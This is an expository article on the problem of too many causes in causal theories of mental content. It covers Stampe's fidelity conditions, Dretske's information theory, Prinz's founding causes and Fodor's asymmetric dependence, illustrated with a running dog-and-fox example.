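# The problem of too many causes in causal theories of mental content

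## What causal theories of thought try to explain, and why simple ones count too many causes

A causal theory of mental content explains how thoughts come to be about things. A thought's content is the thing it is about, such as dogs, or the state of affairs the thinker has in mind, such as that a dog is present. On a causal theory, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them in the right way. Philosophers of mind, several of them at the University of Wisconsin, developed the idea mainly from the late 1970s onwards. They almost immediately ran into a problem that still divides them, which is that any event in a brain has a great many causes, but the thought that occurs is about very few of them.

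On these theories, dogs cause a mental representation, which is an inner state that has content, such as the firing of a particular set of neurons. Each occurrence of a representation is a token of it, and to token a representation is to produce such an occurrence. Someone who meets three dogs on a walk may token her representation of dogs three times. She may also token it when a fox crosses the path at dusk, which would be a mistake. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a token occurs although what it represents is absent. People get things wrong so often that a theory of content that doesn't allow for misrepresentation can hardly be a theory of human thought.

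### What would count as an explanation

Beliefs are true or false, but neurons, as biology describes them, are neither, and it is hard to see how a piece of tissue could be about anything. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) took the worry to be that aboutness might have no place in the natural order. He held that the worry would be relieved if a theorist could at least complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if C", where R is a representation, S is a state of affairs, and C is a naturalistic condition. A naturalistic condition is stated without semantic or intentional terms, such as "meaning", "reference", "belief" and "intention", or any other term that presupposes content. Fodor admitted in a note that no general test identifies the forbidden terms, and he left the matter to intuition. Intuition is enough in clear cases, but it leaves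 room for dispute over words like "normal" and "function", which sound biological but may presuppose somebody's purposes.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa illustrate the requirement with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, which does not meet it. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the speaker's intention to produce some effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be a good account of speech, but the intention and the audience's recognition of it already have content, so the account assumes what a causal theorist wants to explain.

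Some signs have derived meaning, which they get from the minds of the people who use them. The sign "%" means per cent, and a red octagon at a junction means stop, because people agree to use them that way. Thoughts cannot all get their content by agreement, because people must already be able to think in order to agree on anything. Causal theorists therefore look for underived content, and most of them look for it in thought before language. Adams and Aizawa give some reasons for this order: thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication did, infants seem to represent a good deal before they can talk, and some animals that think may have too little social life to support a rich system of signals.

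### Why causation looked promising

The older idea was that a mental representation works like a picture and represents whatever it resembles. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation* opened the modern discussion, pointed out the problem with this. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as closely, but it is a photograph of Judy. A poor photograph of Judy may not look much like either twin, and it is still of her. Apparently it is of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it, by being the one in front of the camera.

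Fodor gave three reasons to prefer causation to resemblance as the basis of representation. First, causation has a direction, as representation does. Resemblance runs both ways, so a sitter resembles a portrait if the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Second, causation holds between particular things. However alike two tigers are, only one of them left this set of prints, and a thought about *this tiger* must likewise pick out one animal. Third, causal relations belong to the natural order if anything does, whereas resemblance may depend partly on who is judging.

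Some things in nature also seem to have meaning without any mind being involved. The number of rings in a tree stump represents the tree's age. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, whether or not anyone is there to infer it. Grice called this natural meaning. Given certain background conditions, a sign with natural meaning occurs only if what it means is true. If Colleen's spots naturally mean measles, then Colleen has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has non-natural meaning, because it means the same thing whether or not she has measles. Thoughts also have non-natural meaning, since people can falsely believe that Colleen has measles.

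Smoke is an attractive starting point for a causal theory because its tight connection with its cause lets it mean fire without an interpreter. But the same connection prevents smoke from ever being false. A causal theorist who starts with smoke therefore has to loosen the connection enough to allow for mistakes, without bringing in an interpreter.

### The simple formula and its unwanted causes

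In its simplest form the theory is a single line:

"X" means X if Xs cause "X"s.

The letter in quotation marks stands for the representation and the bare letter for what it represents. Theorists define the causal relation differently, as Adams and Aizawa note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Stampe took it to be a relation between individual things, and Fodor, in his later work, took it to be a law connecting properties. Fred Dretske, another of the Wisconsin philosophers, took it to be a relation of information, roughly a reliable correlation that would also hold in cases that have not come up. All of these accounts face the difficulty below in some form.

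Fodor called the simple version the "crude causal theory". In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins notes two faults in it: some things that are not cats cause tokens of "cat", and not all cats cause them. The literature grew out of the first fault. The second looks easier to repair. Most cats never enter a given person's thoughts, but a theorist can try appealing to what a cat *would* cause if it came into view.

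Suppose Ada has a pattern of neural activity, D, that by ordinary standards represents dogs. For example, it occurs when she sees dogs and leads her to say "dog". The formula is supposed to explain why D means dog. But many things besides dogs cause D, and these causes extend beyond the dog along three dimensions: spread, depth and superimposition.

Spread is the number of different kinds of thing that can cause D. A fox will cause D if the light is poor, the distance great or the angle odd. So will some wolves, a stuffed dog, or a dog made of papier mâché. A dose of LSD, a brain tumour or a set of microelectrodes in the right place might also cause D, though none of these looks like a dog. Finally, language and other thoughts can cause D. Someone asks Ada, "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", and she thinks of dogs. The question caused D, but D does not mean that question, let alone *dog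 or question about Fido*.

In the Fido case, Ada makes no mistake when the question causes D, whereas she is wrong about what is in front of her when a fox causes it. She has understood the question and come up with the right animal. Adams and Aizawa use the case in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes to show that the unwanted causes would be a problem even for a thinker who never made a mistake.

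All of these cases raise what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state that both dogs and foxes cause means *dog* and not *dog-or-fox*. The name comes from logic, where a disjunction is a statement joined by "or". The same problem arises for every other cause on the list, and the list has no obvious end.

Depth concerns the length of the causal chain. Suppose that this time there really is a dog, in good light, three metres away. Even leaving aside background conditions, such as Ada's being awake, the dog is only one of many causes of D. Light travels from its coat to her eye, a pattern forms on the retina, signals pass along the optic nerve, activity spreads through the visual cortex, and D occurs. Each of these links causes D. If Ada hears the dog instead, the causes include the sound of barking, the vibration of her eardrum and the movement of the small bones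 in her middle ear. The chain also runs back past the dog to its parents, its remote ancestors and eventually the Big Bang. Because the formula requires only causing, it counts even the Big Bang as something D means, which nobody accepts.

The distality problem is to explain why a state D is about the dog and not about the light, the retinal pattern or another link in the causal chain. Causes far from the thinker, like the dog, are called distal, and near ones, like the retinal pattern, are called proximal. Good viewing conditions do not solve the problem, because even in perfect light the dog causes D by way of the retina.

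Superimposition remains even after someone has chosen the dog as the relevant link in the causal chain. W. V. Quine used rabbits to illustrate this when discussing how a linguist might translate an unknown language. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a stage in the history of a rabbit. The same is true of dogs. These are different things to think about, since one dog has many undetached parts and lives through many stages. But whenever Ada faces a dog, she also faces undetached dog parts and a stage of a dog, and no experiment could present her with one of these without the others. Any regularity that links dogs to D links undetached dog parts to D equally well. The coextension problem is how to choose between properties that, like these, always occur together.

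Some of these three problems are harder to address than others. Foxes and dogs often appear separately, so a theorist can look for a difference in how each produces D. The dog and the retinal pattern usually occur together, but a hologram or a well-aimed projector could put the pattern on Ada's retina with no dog in the room. The dog and its undetached parts can't occur separately, so a theorist has no such cases to compare. A restriction that rules out foxes may therefore fail to rule out retinal patterns, and one that rules out both may still fail to rule out undetached parts.

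### Why the simple formula makes error impossible

The disjunction problem adds unwanted items to the content of D and also makes it impossible for Ada to be mistaken.

At dusk a fox causes Ada to token D. D means dog, so she has misrepresented the fox. The formula has to explain why D means dog, but according to the formula, D means whatever causes it. Both dogs and foxes cause D, and the formula gives no reason to count the dogs and leave out the foxes, so it implies that D means *dog-or-fox*. A fox is a dog-or-fox, so the formula also implies that D was true of the animal Ada saw and that she made no mistake.

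The problem gets worse if a representation means whatever its tokens occur with most reliably, as a theorist might propose because foxes cause D only occasionally. Fodor showed this with two arbitrary types of situation, S and T. Suppose that dogs cause ninety-five of every hundred tokens of D and foxes cause the other five. Then D occurs with dogs in ninety-five cases and with dogs-or-foxes in all hundred, so if the best correlation fixes the content, D means dog-or-fox. A disjunction always does at least as well as either of its parts, because adding an item can never reduce the number of matching cases. Calling the fox-caused tokens "wild" and setting them aside, as Fodor says all causal accounts of misrepresentation in some way do, does not help either. A token is wild only relative to a content that someone has already fixed, and if D means dog-or-fox, the tokens that foxes cause are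 not wild.

The same thing can happen with any other candidate error. Whatever makes Ada token D when no dog is there is a cause of D, and so goes on the list of things that D means. Every token of D therefore has a cause on the list, so none of them can be an error.

Fodor also gives a shorter argument that does not depend on disjunctions. Suppose a token is caused by the same state of affairs that would make it true. A picture can be of something merely possible, such as a unicorn, but only something actual can be a cause. So if a state of affairs S caused the token, S is the case and the token is true. On this view, a token cannot have content without being true, much as smoke cannot mean fire unless there is a fire. Fodor did not claim that this argument was decisive, only that nobody working on the Wisconsin theories had yet found a way around it. He called the result "Plato's problem",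 after the ancient puzzle of how false belief is possible.

If we accept the conclusion and say that people think in disjunctions without knowing it, we have trouble explaining behaviour as well as error. Psychologists explain what people do by what they think. For example, Ada crossed the road because she thought there was a dog ahead and she is afraid of dogs. If the content of her thought was *dog or fox or stuffed dog or effect of LSD or question about Fido*, and so on without end, it is hard to see how any general law of behaviour could include it.

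### Wittgenstein's punch, and how the problem got its name

The problem is older than current causal theories of mental content. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell proposed a causal account of desire that appeals to effects, whereas the formula above appeals to causes. As *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) explains, a hungry animal becomes restless and goes through a series of movements, which Russell called a behaviour-cycle, until some result ends the series and the animal settles down. That result is the purpose of the cycle, and to desire something is to be in the middle of a cycle that has it as its purpose. The definition was attractive because it does not mention what the animal has in mind.

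Ludwig Wittgenstein answered with an example in *Philosophical Remarks*. I want to eat an apple, but someone punches me in the stomach and I lose my appetite. On Russell's account, "the punch was the thing I originally wanted". Wittgenstein did not name Russell, but Griffin finds little doubt that he was the target. The example has the same structure as the fox and the dog. Only one of the many things that can stop a person from looking for an apple is what the person wanted, but the causal definition counts all of them as the thing wanted.

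Russell himself had used nearly the same objection in 1913, against William James's account of knowledge. He imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and falling on the way into a coal-cellar, where the dog had fallen too. He would have found the dog, but nobody would say that he had known where it was. Griffin uses a version of this example against Russell's later theory of desire. If the cellar is empty, the fall still ends the search, so the theory implies that Russell desired the fall.

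Griffin also considers a repair on Russell's behalf, an early example of a kind of move that recurs. It defines the purpose of a behaviour-cycle as the result that *tends* to end cycles of that kind. This rules out unusual endings, since searches for dogs seldom end in coal-cellars and searches for apples seldom end with a punch. But the repair requires already knowing which stretches of behaviour are searches for dogs. If we sort behaviour by what the agent is after, the definition presupposes the notion of content, and if we sort it some other way, how often a result ends cycles of a given kind depends on the sorting we chose.

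Wittgenstein drew a stronger conclusion than most causal theorists would accept. Baumann's *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* reconstructs his view as holding that a desire is tied to its content logically, and that no contingent fact about what quiets a person could establish that tie. Someone can get the ham sandwich she wanted and still be hungry, or be content with the cheese one she did not want. Causal theorists can accept these points about satisfaction and conclude only that Russell picked the wrong causal relation.

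Stampe's 1977 paper discussed the problem for representations in general. Blows to the head might make a person token her representation of dogs, but nobody wants that representation to mean blows to the head. A theorist therefore has to separate the causes that determine what a representation is about from those that merely trigger it. Stampe's attempts to do this included appeals to function and to what he called fidelity conditions. Fodor's 1984 paper gave the problem the form in which most philosophers now know it. Fodor thought that something along causal lines was the best hope for a psychology of beliefs and desires, and he wanted defenders of the approach to see the difficulties it faced.

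### Three demands on any restriction

Defenders of the causal idea have to add a condition to the formula, so that "X" means X if Xs cause "X"s *in way W*. The rest of the debate is about what W is, and W has to meet three requirements.

It must be naturalistic, so the theorist has to say what W is without using meaning, reference, belief or any related notion. It must select the right causes. For Ada that means the dog rather than the fox, the electrodes, the question about Fido, the retinal pattern or, on the stricter view, the undetached dog parts. And it must allow for error, so that a token of D still means dog on the evening when a fox caused it.

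A theory can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. Fodor pointed out that a condition could be fully naturalistic and still fit more than one candidate, leaving it unsettled which of them a representation was about. The Fido question shows that selection can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. And if Ada lived where only dogs could set off D, foxes would no longer compete to be its content, but she would also have no chance to be wrong.

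A theory can easily meet the last two demands by giving up the first. Let W be "when Ada is not mistaken". This excludes the fox, and it allows for error because it mentions error. But to be mistaken is to represent something as being so when it is not, and anyone who understands that already has the notion of content. No causal theorist proposes anything so blatant, but the suspicion is that subtler proposals do the same thing less visibly. Adams and Aizawa report in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that no approach commands general agreement, and that, beyond the technical faults of each, the recurring trouble is the risk of bringing semantic notions back in unnoticed.

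The strongest version of the charge is that the first demand conflicts with the other two, because any W that selects the right causes and leaves room for error will rely on content somewhere. This is a claim about every restriction anyone could devise, so finding several circular proposals would not establish it. A single restriction that met all three demands would refute it.

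## Restricting the causes to normal conditions or to a period of learning

Ada took the fox for a dog because the light was bad. Several of the other unwanted causes of D, the neural pattern that represents dogs for her, also involve something abnormal, such as a drug, a tumour or an electrode. So one natural way to fill in W is to say that a state is about whatever causes it when nothing interferes. Dogs cause D and foxes don't when Ada is sober and awake and sees them in daylight from a few metres away.

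### Stampe's fidelity conditions

Stampe proposed a restriction of this kind in 1977, under the name of fidelity conditions. In one of his examples, a tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump represent twelve years of growth. In a drought the tree may add none, and Stampe allowed that borers, or an evil tree demon, might also produce rings. On his account, the rings represent age because of a conditional: *if* certain conditions hold, the tree's age causes it to have a matching number of rings. Rings, unlike smoke, can therefore misrepresent, since a twelve-year-old tree that lived through one drought may have only eleven.

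For Ada, the restriction excludes LSD, electrodes and the fox at dusk. It also has a sensible result for someone who confuses foxes with dogs in broad daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that such a person may have no representation of dogs, only one of the dog family in general. But hearing a question about Fido is normal, so the restriction doesn't exclude it, and it doesn't exclude the causes in the chain between the dog and D either.

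It is also unclear what makes a condition normal. The height of the mercury in an old-fashioned thermometer depends on both the temperature and the pressure of the surrounding air. The height follows the temperature if the pressure is constant, but it follows the pressure if the temperature is constant, so someone could also use the column as a pressure gauge. A theorist who says that the column represents temperature under normal conditions has already counted pressure as one of the conditions, and nothing in the physics favours that choice over counting temperature as a condition and pressure as what is represented. The same problem arises for D, which comes and goes with the dog when the light is steady, and with the light when the dog stays put.

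We decide which cause a thermometer represents, and which causes are background conditions, by asking what the thermometer is for. Fodor noticed that the persuasive examples of normal conditions all seemed to depend on purposes in this way, and he offered a coin in his pocket as a contrast. Its diameter varies with the temperature of the air and with the temperature of his body. Nobody uses the coin to measure anything, and he saw no grounds for saying that it represents one of these temperatures while the other is a background condition. A thermometer gets its purpose from people's intentions, which a causal theorist can't appeal to. The theorist therefore needs either a kind of normality that doesn't depend on purposes or a kind of purpose that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Stampe doubted that statistical normality would be much use for living systems, and expected fidelity conditions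 to be those in which a system functions well. That leads to theories of biological function, which have their own literature.

Fodor had two objections that would still apply even if someone listed the normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a certain amount of light, a certain distance, and no drugs in the blood.

One problem with restricting the causes to normal conditions is that the conditions may become part of the content. If a mental symbol D goes with dogs in good light at short range, the theory must explain why D means *dog* rather than *dog in good light at short range*. When a voltmeter reads zero, we take it to mean that there is no voltage, not that either there is no voltage or the terminals have corroded. But we rely on knowing what the voltmeter is for, so the example doesn't explain why D means *dog*.

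The other problem is that different conditions may fix different contents. Even if D means *dog* in daylight, it doesn't follow that D means *dog* at dusk, when Ada made her mistake. Both dogs and foxes cause D at dusk, so the method that gave *dog* for daylight gives *dog-or-fox* for dusk, and Ada is right both times. Fodor made the point with the borers. If tree rings represent age when a tree has grown normally, it doesn't follow that rings made by borers represent age inaccurately. They might instead represent what the borers did.

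A defender can answer that D must mean at dusk what it means at noon, because content belongs to a type of state rather than to its single occurrences. That seems fair, since the same neurons fire on both occasions, but it shows only that D has one content, not why noon rather than dusk should fix it.

Even if someone could list the normal conditions, a further problem would remain. If D means whatever causes it in those conditions, then no token of D that occurs in them can be false. Fodor recognised this as a relative of verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best circumstances for finding out. He thought that causal theorists should accept this consequence, although Paul Boghossian later argued in general terms that nobody could specify such circumstances without mentioning beliefs. Cummins raises a similar doubt in *Covariance II*, where he points out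 that a cat is sure to cause a thought of cats only in a thinker who is attentive and draws the right inferences from the right background knowledge, all of which already involves content. The list of conditions may be short for recognising a dog at three metres, but nobody recognises protons by looking, and it is hard to imagine listing the conditions for thoughts about them without mentioning what the thinker knows.

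### Dretske's theory of information

Dretske's idea was to look for the good conditions in the thinker's own past. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver. Dretske wanted to know *what* information a particular signal carries, and he kept from the mathematics the idea that this depends on probabilities. His definition, as restated by Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is as follows:

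A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is an object, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if this is certain given the reading. Because of the clause about k alone, a signal carries no information about what was already certain given k.

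Dretske's requirement of certainty is demanding, but he had reasons for it. If the required probability were only 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog and the information that it is hungry by making each 0.91 probable. But if the two are independent, the probability that the animal is a hungry dog is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry that information. Chains of signals raise a similar problem. If each link is 0.91 reliable, the last signal may make the original fact less than 0.9 probable, even though every link meets the threshold. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary. Someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

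Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement of certainty a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's plan. The usual worry is that nothing is quite certain. The spring in a gauge could break, or a prankster could tamper with the gauge. Dretske answered that when we talk about information, we always treat some circumstances as fixed. He called these channel conditions, and within them the probability of a broken spring counts as zero.

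The probabilities must also come from laws rather than coincidence. If your phone happened to ring whenever mine did, your phone would still carry no information about who was calling me.

On this definition, information can't be false, because if the probability that s is F is 1, then s is F. A signal also carries more than one piece of information. For example, any signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Dretske therefore needed two further steps to get from information to the content of a thought.

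Dretske first distinguished two ways of carrying information. In his example, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the information that there is coffee in the cup and nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A photograph can't carry that information without also showing roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup has. He called the sentence's way digital and the photograph's analog, and on his account seeing is analog and believing is digital. A state's content is the most specific information it carries about its object, so if D carries the information that something is a dog, and therefore also that it is an animal, D's content is *dog*.

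The other step was to allow for error. Dretske compared a brain state to a patch of blue ink on a map. The ink means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless map-maker puts it in the wrong place. No one assigns a pattern of neurons the function of carrying information, but Dretske held that the pattern acquires one during learning. Adults show a child birds and other things, and correct her, until some state in her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she then points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the state falsely represents the aeroplane as a bird.

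Ada's parents showed her dogs at close range and in good light, and D came to carry the information that a dog was present. Suppose she had the concept by her fourth birthday. The fox came later, so D misrepresented it as a dog.

### The fox that came a day early

Fodor called the move "ingenious but hopeless". Some of his objections concern the learning period itself. It has no clear end, and children use words both correctly and incorrectly in the same week, so it is hard to see how the sharp difference between truth and falsity could depend on when learning stopped. An innate state has no learning period, so it seems unable to be false. Cummins considers stipulating that learning is complete only when the learner's state has become a perfect indicator, but he says there may then be no cases of learning.

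Fodor's main argument would apply even if a whistle marked the end of training. Suppose that Ada's training ended on a Friday and that the fox she met at dusk on Saturday caused D, which is the error the theory was meant to explain. Nothing in Ada's head made her better at telling foxes from dogs on Thursday, so the fox would also have caused D if she had met it at dusk that day. Information depends on what would happen as well as on what did, so even during training D was not a state that only dogs could cause. Given D, the probability of a dog was less than 1, and the probability of a dog or a fox was 1 (leaving other causes aside). D therefore carried the information *dog-or-fox* when it acquired its content, and the theory implies that Ada was right on Saturday.

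Dretske's demand for certainty makes this problem worse. If foxes could cause the state D, then D doesn't carry the information that a dog is present, even when a dog causes it. On a looser theory, one could still say that D mostly indicated dogs.

One way out is to require good light. Dretske did say that teachers take care to provide signals strong enough to carry the information. A fox at dusk on Thursday would not have met that standard, so perhaps it doesn't count. But then the poor light rules out the fox, and the day makes no difference, since a fox at dusk would be equally irrelevant on Saturday. This returns us to the theory that normal conditions fix content, which still has to explain why conditions in daylight should determine what D means at dusk. Cummins reads Dretske this way, taking the learning period to be one more appeal to ideal conditions, with the added and implausible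 claim that those conditions really obtain while people learn.

Another possible solution is to treat the absence of foxes as a channel condition. If no fox could have turned up where Ada learned, the probability of a dog, given D, was 1 there. But Dretske's view of a similar case conflicts with this solution. In that case, a planet has two liquids that look alike, water and a chemically different liquid that philosophers call XYZ, and a person learns the word "water" from samples of only one of them. According to Fodor, Dretske held that this person's concept covers both. By the same reasoning, Ada's concept could cover foxes even if she met none while learning. Dretske also admitted that what we treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. He thought this harmless in a theory of knowledge, because our ordinary talk of knowing is loose in the same way. It is a bigger problem in a theory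 of content, where we can't let somebody's interests decide which possibilities to ignore.

### The teacher's intention and the receiver's knowledge

Dogs and foxes differed in an obvious way during Ada's training, because her parents would have corrected her if a fox had caused her to say "dog". Fodor offered Dretske this reply but predicted that Dretske would refuse it. The reply bases content on what the teacher would approve of instead of what D correlates with, and it works only because the teacher intends to teach the concept *dog*. That intention has content, so the theory would explain the content of Ada's thoughts by appeal to the content of her parents' thoughts.

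Dretske's 1983 summary, which appeared before Fodor's paper, describes the teacher's part only as "some kind of appropriate feedback". In that account, the sensitivity the child ends up with matters, however she acquired it. Dretske used this to answer a different question, which was why a child who learns about water acquires the concept *water* and not *oxygen*, when every sample she sees contains oxygen atoms. He answered that she can be tested with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and she won't respond to them. This answer doesn't depend on the teacher's purposes.

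This is a good answer about oxygen, but the same test gives the wrong result for foxes, because Ada does respond when shown a fox at dusk. If her sensitivity determines what she learned, she learned *dog-or-fox*. If the teacher's aims determine it, the account is no longer naturalistic. The test also can't separate dogs from undetached dog parts, because the two always occur together.

A child who tries to pat a fox may discover her mistake without anyone correcting her. Dretske's 1988 theory takes roughly this approach, with conditioning in place of the teacher. As Stich summarises it, a state acquires the function of indicating something when it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning still fails to make misrepresentation possible.

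The definition of information also contains a suspicious word, since k is what the receiver already *knows*, and knowledge requires belief, which has content. Dretske replied that we can eliminate k by applying the definition again. In his chess example, I learn from a signal that your knight is not on a certain square. If I already know that your other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares it could have reached, the same signal carries the information that the knight is on that one. It carries less information for someone without this knowledge. But I learned where your other pieces were from earlier signals, and the information those carried depended on what I knew then. If we continue backwards, we reach signals that carry information whatever the receiver already knows, as a thermometer reading does, because of a lawful connection.

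Unlike the replies about foxes, this one seems to me to succeed, at least for the concepts that matter most. A child acquiring her first concepts has little or no prior knowledge (k), so the definition applies to her without it. Dretske accepted that her signals must therefore carry more information by themselves. But she acquires k later, and he defined knowledge as belief caused by information. Since beliefs get their contents from learning, k is free of unexplained content only if the learning period is.

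### Prinz's founding causes

Much of the trouble with the learning period comes from its end. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz made the beginning decisive instead. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, sets out the proposal as two conditions. A concept C has X as its content if

1. Xs reliably cause tokens of C, both as things are and in all the nearby possible situations in which the thinker has that concept, and
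2. an X was the incipient cause of C, meaning the one that first brought the concept into being.

Prinz needed the second condition because too many things meet the first. Anything that looks enough like water would cause a thought of water in some nearby situation. The founding cause is meant to determine which of these lookalikes the thought is about.

Suppose that the family dog founded D. Then D doesn't mean *fox*, because foxes didn't found it. This improves on Dretske's theory because it no longer matters whether the fox came on Thursday or on Saturday, or whether anyone would have corrected Ada.

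This doesn't yet show that D means *dog*, however. The family dog that first caused D is also a dog-or-fox, and dogs-or-foxes reliably cause D, so *dog-or-fox* meets both conditions. The dog was also an animal, and it caused D through a retinal pattern, so animals and retinal patterns are rival contents too. Prinz expected his first condition to rule out such rivals, and added what he called semantic markers. A concept refers to a kind of thing if its cause would still trigger it after a change in appearance, and otherwise to things with that appearance. A marker for kinds might exclude *dog-or-fox*, which is hardly a natural kind. But as Artiga objects, monarchs, butterflies and insects are all natural kinds, so the marker can't explain why a concept first caused by a monarch means *monarch* and not *butterfly*.

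Founding causes can also be the wrong ones. Suppose that the first animal to cause D in Ada was a fox, and that every later cause has been a dog. If that first cause fixes the content, D means *fox*, and Ada has been mistaken about every dog since. In a similar case from Artiga, someone forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles all his life. Prinz replied that the concept first applied to the caiman is different from the one used later, but it is hard to place the start of the later concept. If it began with the first crocodile, then by the same reasoning any new kind of cause founds a new concept, including the fox at dusk, and applying the concept to that fox is no longer an error. If it began later, the thinker must have been wrong about every crocodile before a particular one and right about that one. It is more natural to say that the meaning shifted gradually,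 but a theory that fixes content by a single founding event can't easily allow for that.

The words "that concept" raise a further difficulty. To apply the first condition, we have to look at nearby situations in which Ada has the same concept, so we need a way to tell when it is the same. We can't use its content, because that is what the conditions are meant to determine. Artiga considers identifying the concept by the inferences and actions it figures in, but replies that these could be identical in two people whose concepts differ in content. He also doubts that the first condition explains anything. Monarchs would still cause someone's MONARCH thoughts if things were slightly different, but the usual explanation is that the thoughts are about monarchs.

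## Restricting the causes by which ones depend on which

Stampe and Dretske both looked for circumstances in which only dogs would cause D, the neural pattern that represents dogs for Ada. Fodor came to think that nobody should look for such circumstances. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), and with changes in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), he accepted that D has many causes and asked how they are related to one another. A fox can cause D only because dogs can, but dogs could cause D even if foxes couldn't. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence and proposed that D is about the cause on which all the others depend.

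### Why Fodor gave up on ideal circumstances

Those who look for ideal circumstances assume that a thought has stray causes only when something goes wrong. Fodor objected that thoughts have all sorts of causes even when nothing is wrong. In a passage that Boghossian quotes in *Naturalizing Content*, Fodor wrote that tokens of the mental symbol "cow" have various causes, but "they all mean *cow* for all of that".

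Boghossian describes someone whose musing about horses leads to musing about cows. Similarly, Ada's worry about burglars might lead her to think that a dog would help. The worry then causes D, although Ada is awake, sober and not mistaken. To exclude causes like this, the ideal circumstances would have to be ones in which no thought leads to another. Boghossian doubts that biology could describe such circumstances. A biologist may be able to say when eyes and ears are working properly, but they can work properly in someone who is lost in thought.

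Fodor used "robustness" to mean that a symbol keeps its meaning however its tokens are caused. He concluded that a theory of content has to sort the actual causes, without imagining situations in which every token has the same kind of cause. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, point out that the "disjunction problem" is a cluster of problems, which need not share a solution. Mistaking a fox for a dog has little in common with answering a question about Fido or letting one's thoughts drift from burglars to dogs, except that each can produce D with no dog present. Fodor's theory is ambitious partly because it treats them all the same way.

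### The conditions

Fodor started from the idea that error depends on truth. Ada could not take a fox for a dog unless she could think of dogs, but she could think of dogs perfectly well if she never made a mistake. A causal theorist can't use this idea as it stands, because "error" and "truth" presuppose content. Fodor therefore restated it in terms of laws. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, "X" means X if

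1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. whenever Ys, which are not Xs, actually cause "X"s because they are Ys, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' causing "X"s; and
3. this dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a fact about how the causal links arose.

These laws are much looser than those of physics. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's statement that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. They are looser even than that, since most dogs never cause anyone to think of dogs. The law about dogs and D is closer to "dogs often cause D", or perhaps "dogs sometimes cause D".

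To test for dependence, we imagine breaking one causal link and see which others survive. According to Fodor, if dogs could no longer cause D, neither could the question about Fido, and neither could foxes, since a fox causes D only when it is mistaken for a dog. But if foxes could no longer cause D, perhaps because Ada had learned to tell them from dogs in any light, dogs still could.

The same test excludes the content *dog-or-fox*. Once Ada can recognise foxes, it is no longer a law that dogs-or-foxes cause D, but it is still a law that dogs do. If dogs stopped causing D, the law about dogs-or-foxes would fail too. So the disjunctive law depends on the law about dogs, but not the other way round.

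This avoids several of the difficulties with normal conditions and learning periods. D can mean *dog* at dusk as well as at noon, because the fox's power to cause D depends on the dog's at both times. It also doesn't matter whether Ada met the fox before or after her training ended. Nor does the theory require Ada to be right most of the time. If she lived among foxes and saw a dog once a year, D could still mean *dog* even if nearly all her tokens of it were mistakes.

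### Nearby worlds and present links

Talk of "breaking" a link is rather loose. Philosophers often make such claims more precise using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, some closer to the actual world than others. Fodor distrusted possible worlds as an account of laws, but he sometimes used them because he had nothing better, and Boghossian uses them to state the theory.

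Suppose that both cows and cats cause the symbol "cow". On a first attempt at the theory, "cow" means *cow* because there are worlds in which cows cause "cow"s and cats don't, but no worlds in which cats cause "cow"s and cows don't. This is too strong, because there are presumably worlds in which "cow" means *cat*, and in some of those, cats cause "cow"s and cows don't. Fodor's revised version instead requires that some world in which cows cause "cow"s and non-cows don't be closer to the actual world than any world in which some non-cows cause "cow"s and no cows do.

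This gives a sensible result if cats are the only other cause of "cow"s. W is closer than a world in which cats cause "cow"s and cows don't, because W requires only a thinker with sharper eyes, while the other world requires a symbol with quite different connections. So "cow" means *cow*. But trains of thought about horses can also cause "cow"s, and W must exclude these too, since only cows may cause "cow"s there. Boghossian argues from this that Fodor still needs a type 1 situation, one in which only the thing a symbol refers to can cause it.

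The third condition, that the dependence must hold at a given time, rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after enough pairings of food with a bell, the bell does too, but only because food did first. If this past dependence were enough, the dog's salivation would mean *food* in the way that a thought does. Salivation may be a natural sign of food, as smoke is of fire, but it isn't a thought and can't be false. Fodor excluded the case by requiring the bell's effect to depend on food's effect now. After training, it no longer does, since the bell could make the dog salivate even if food couldn't.

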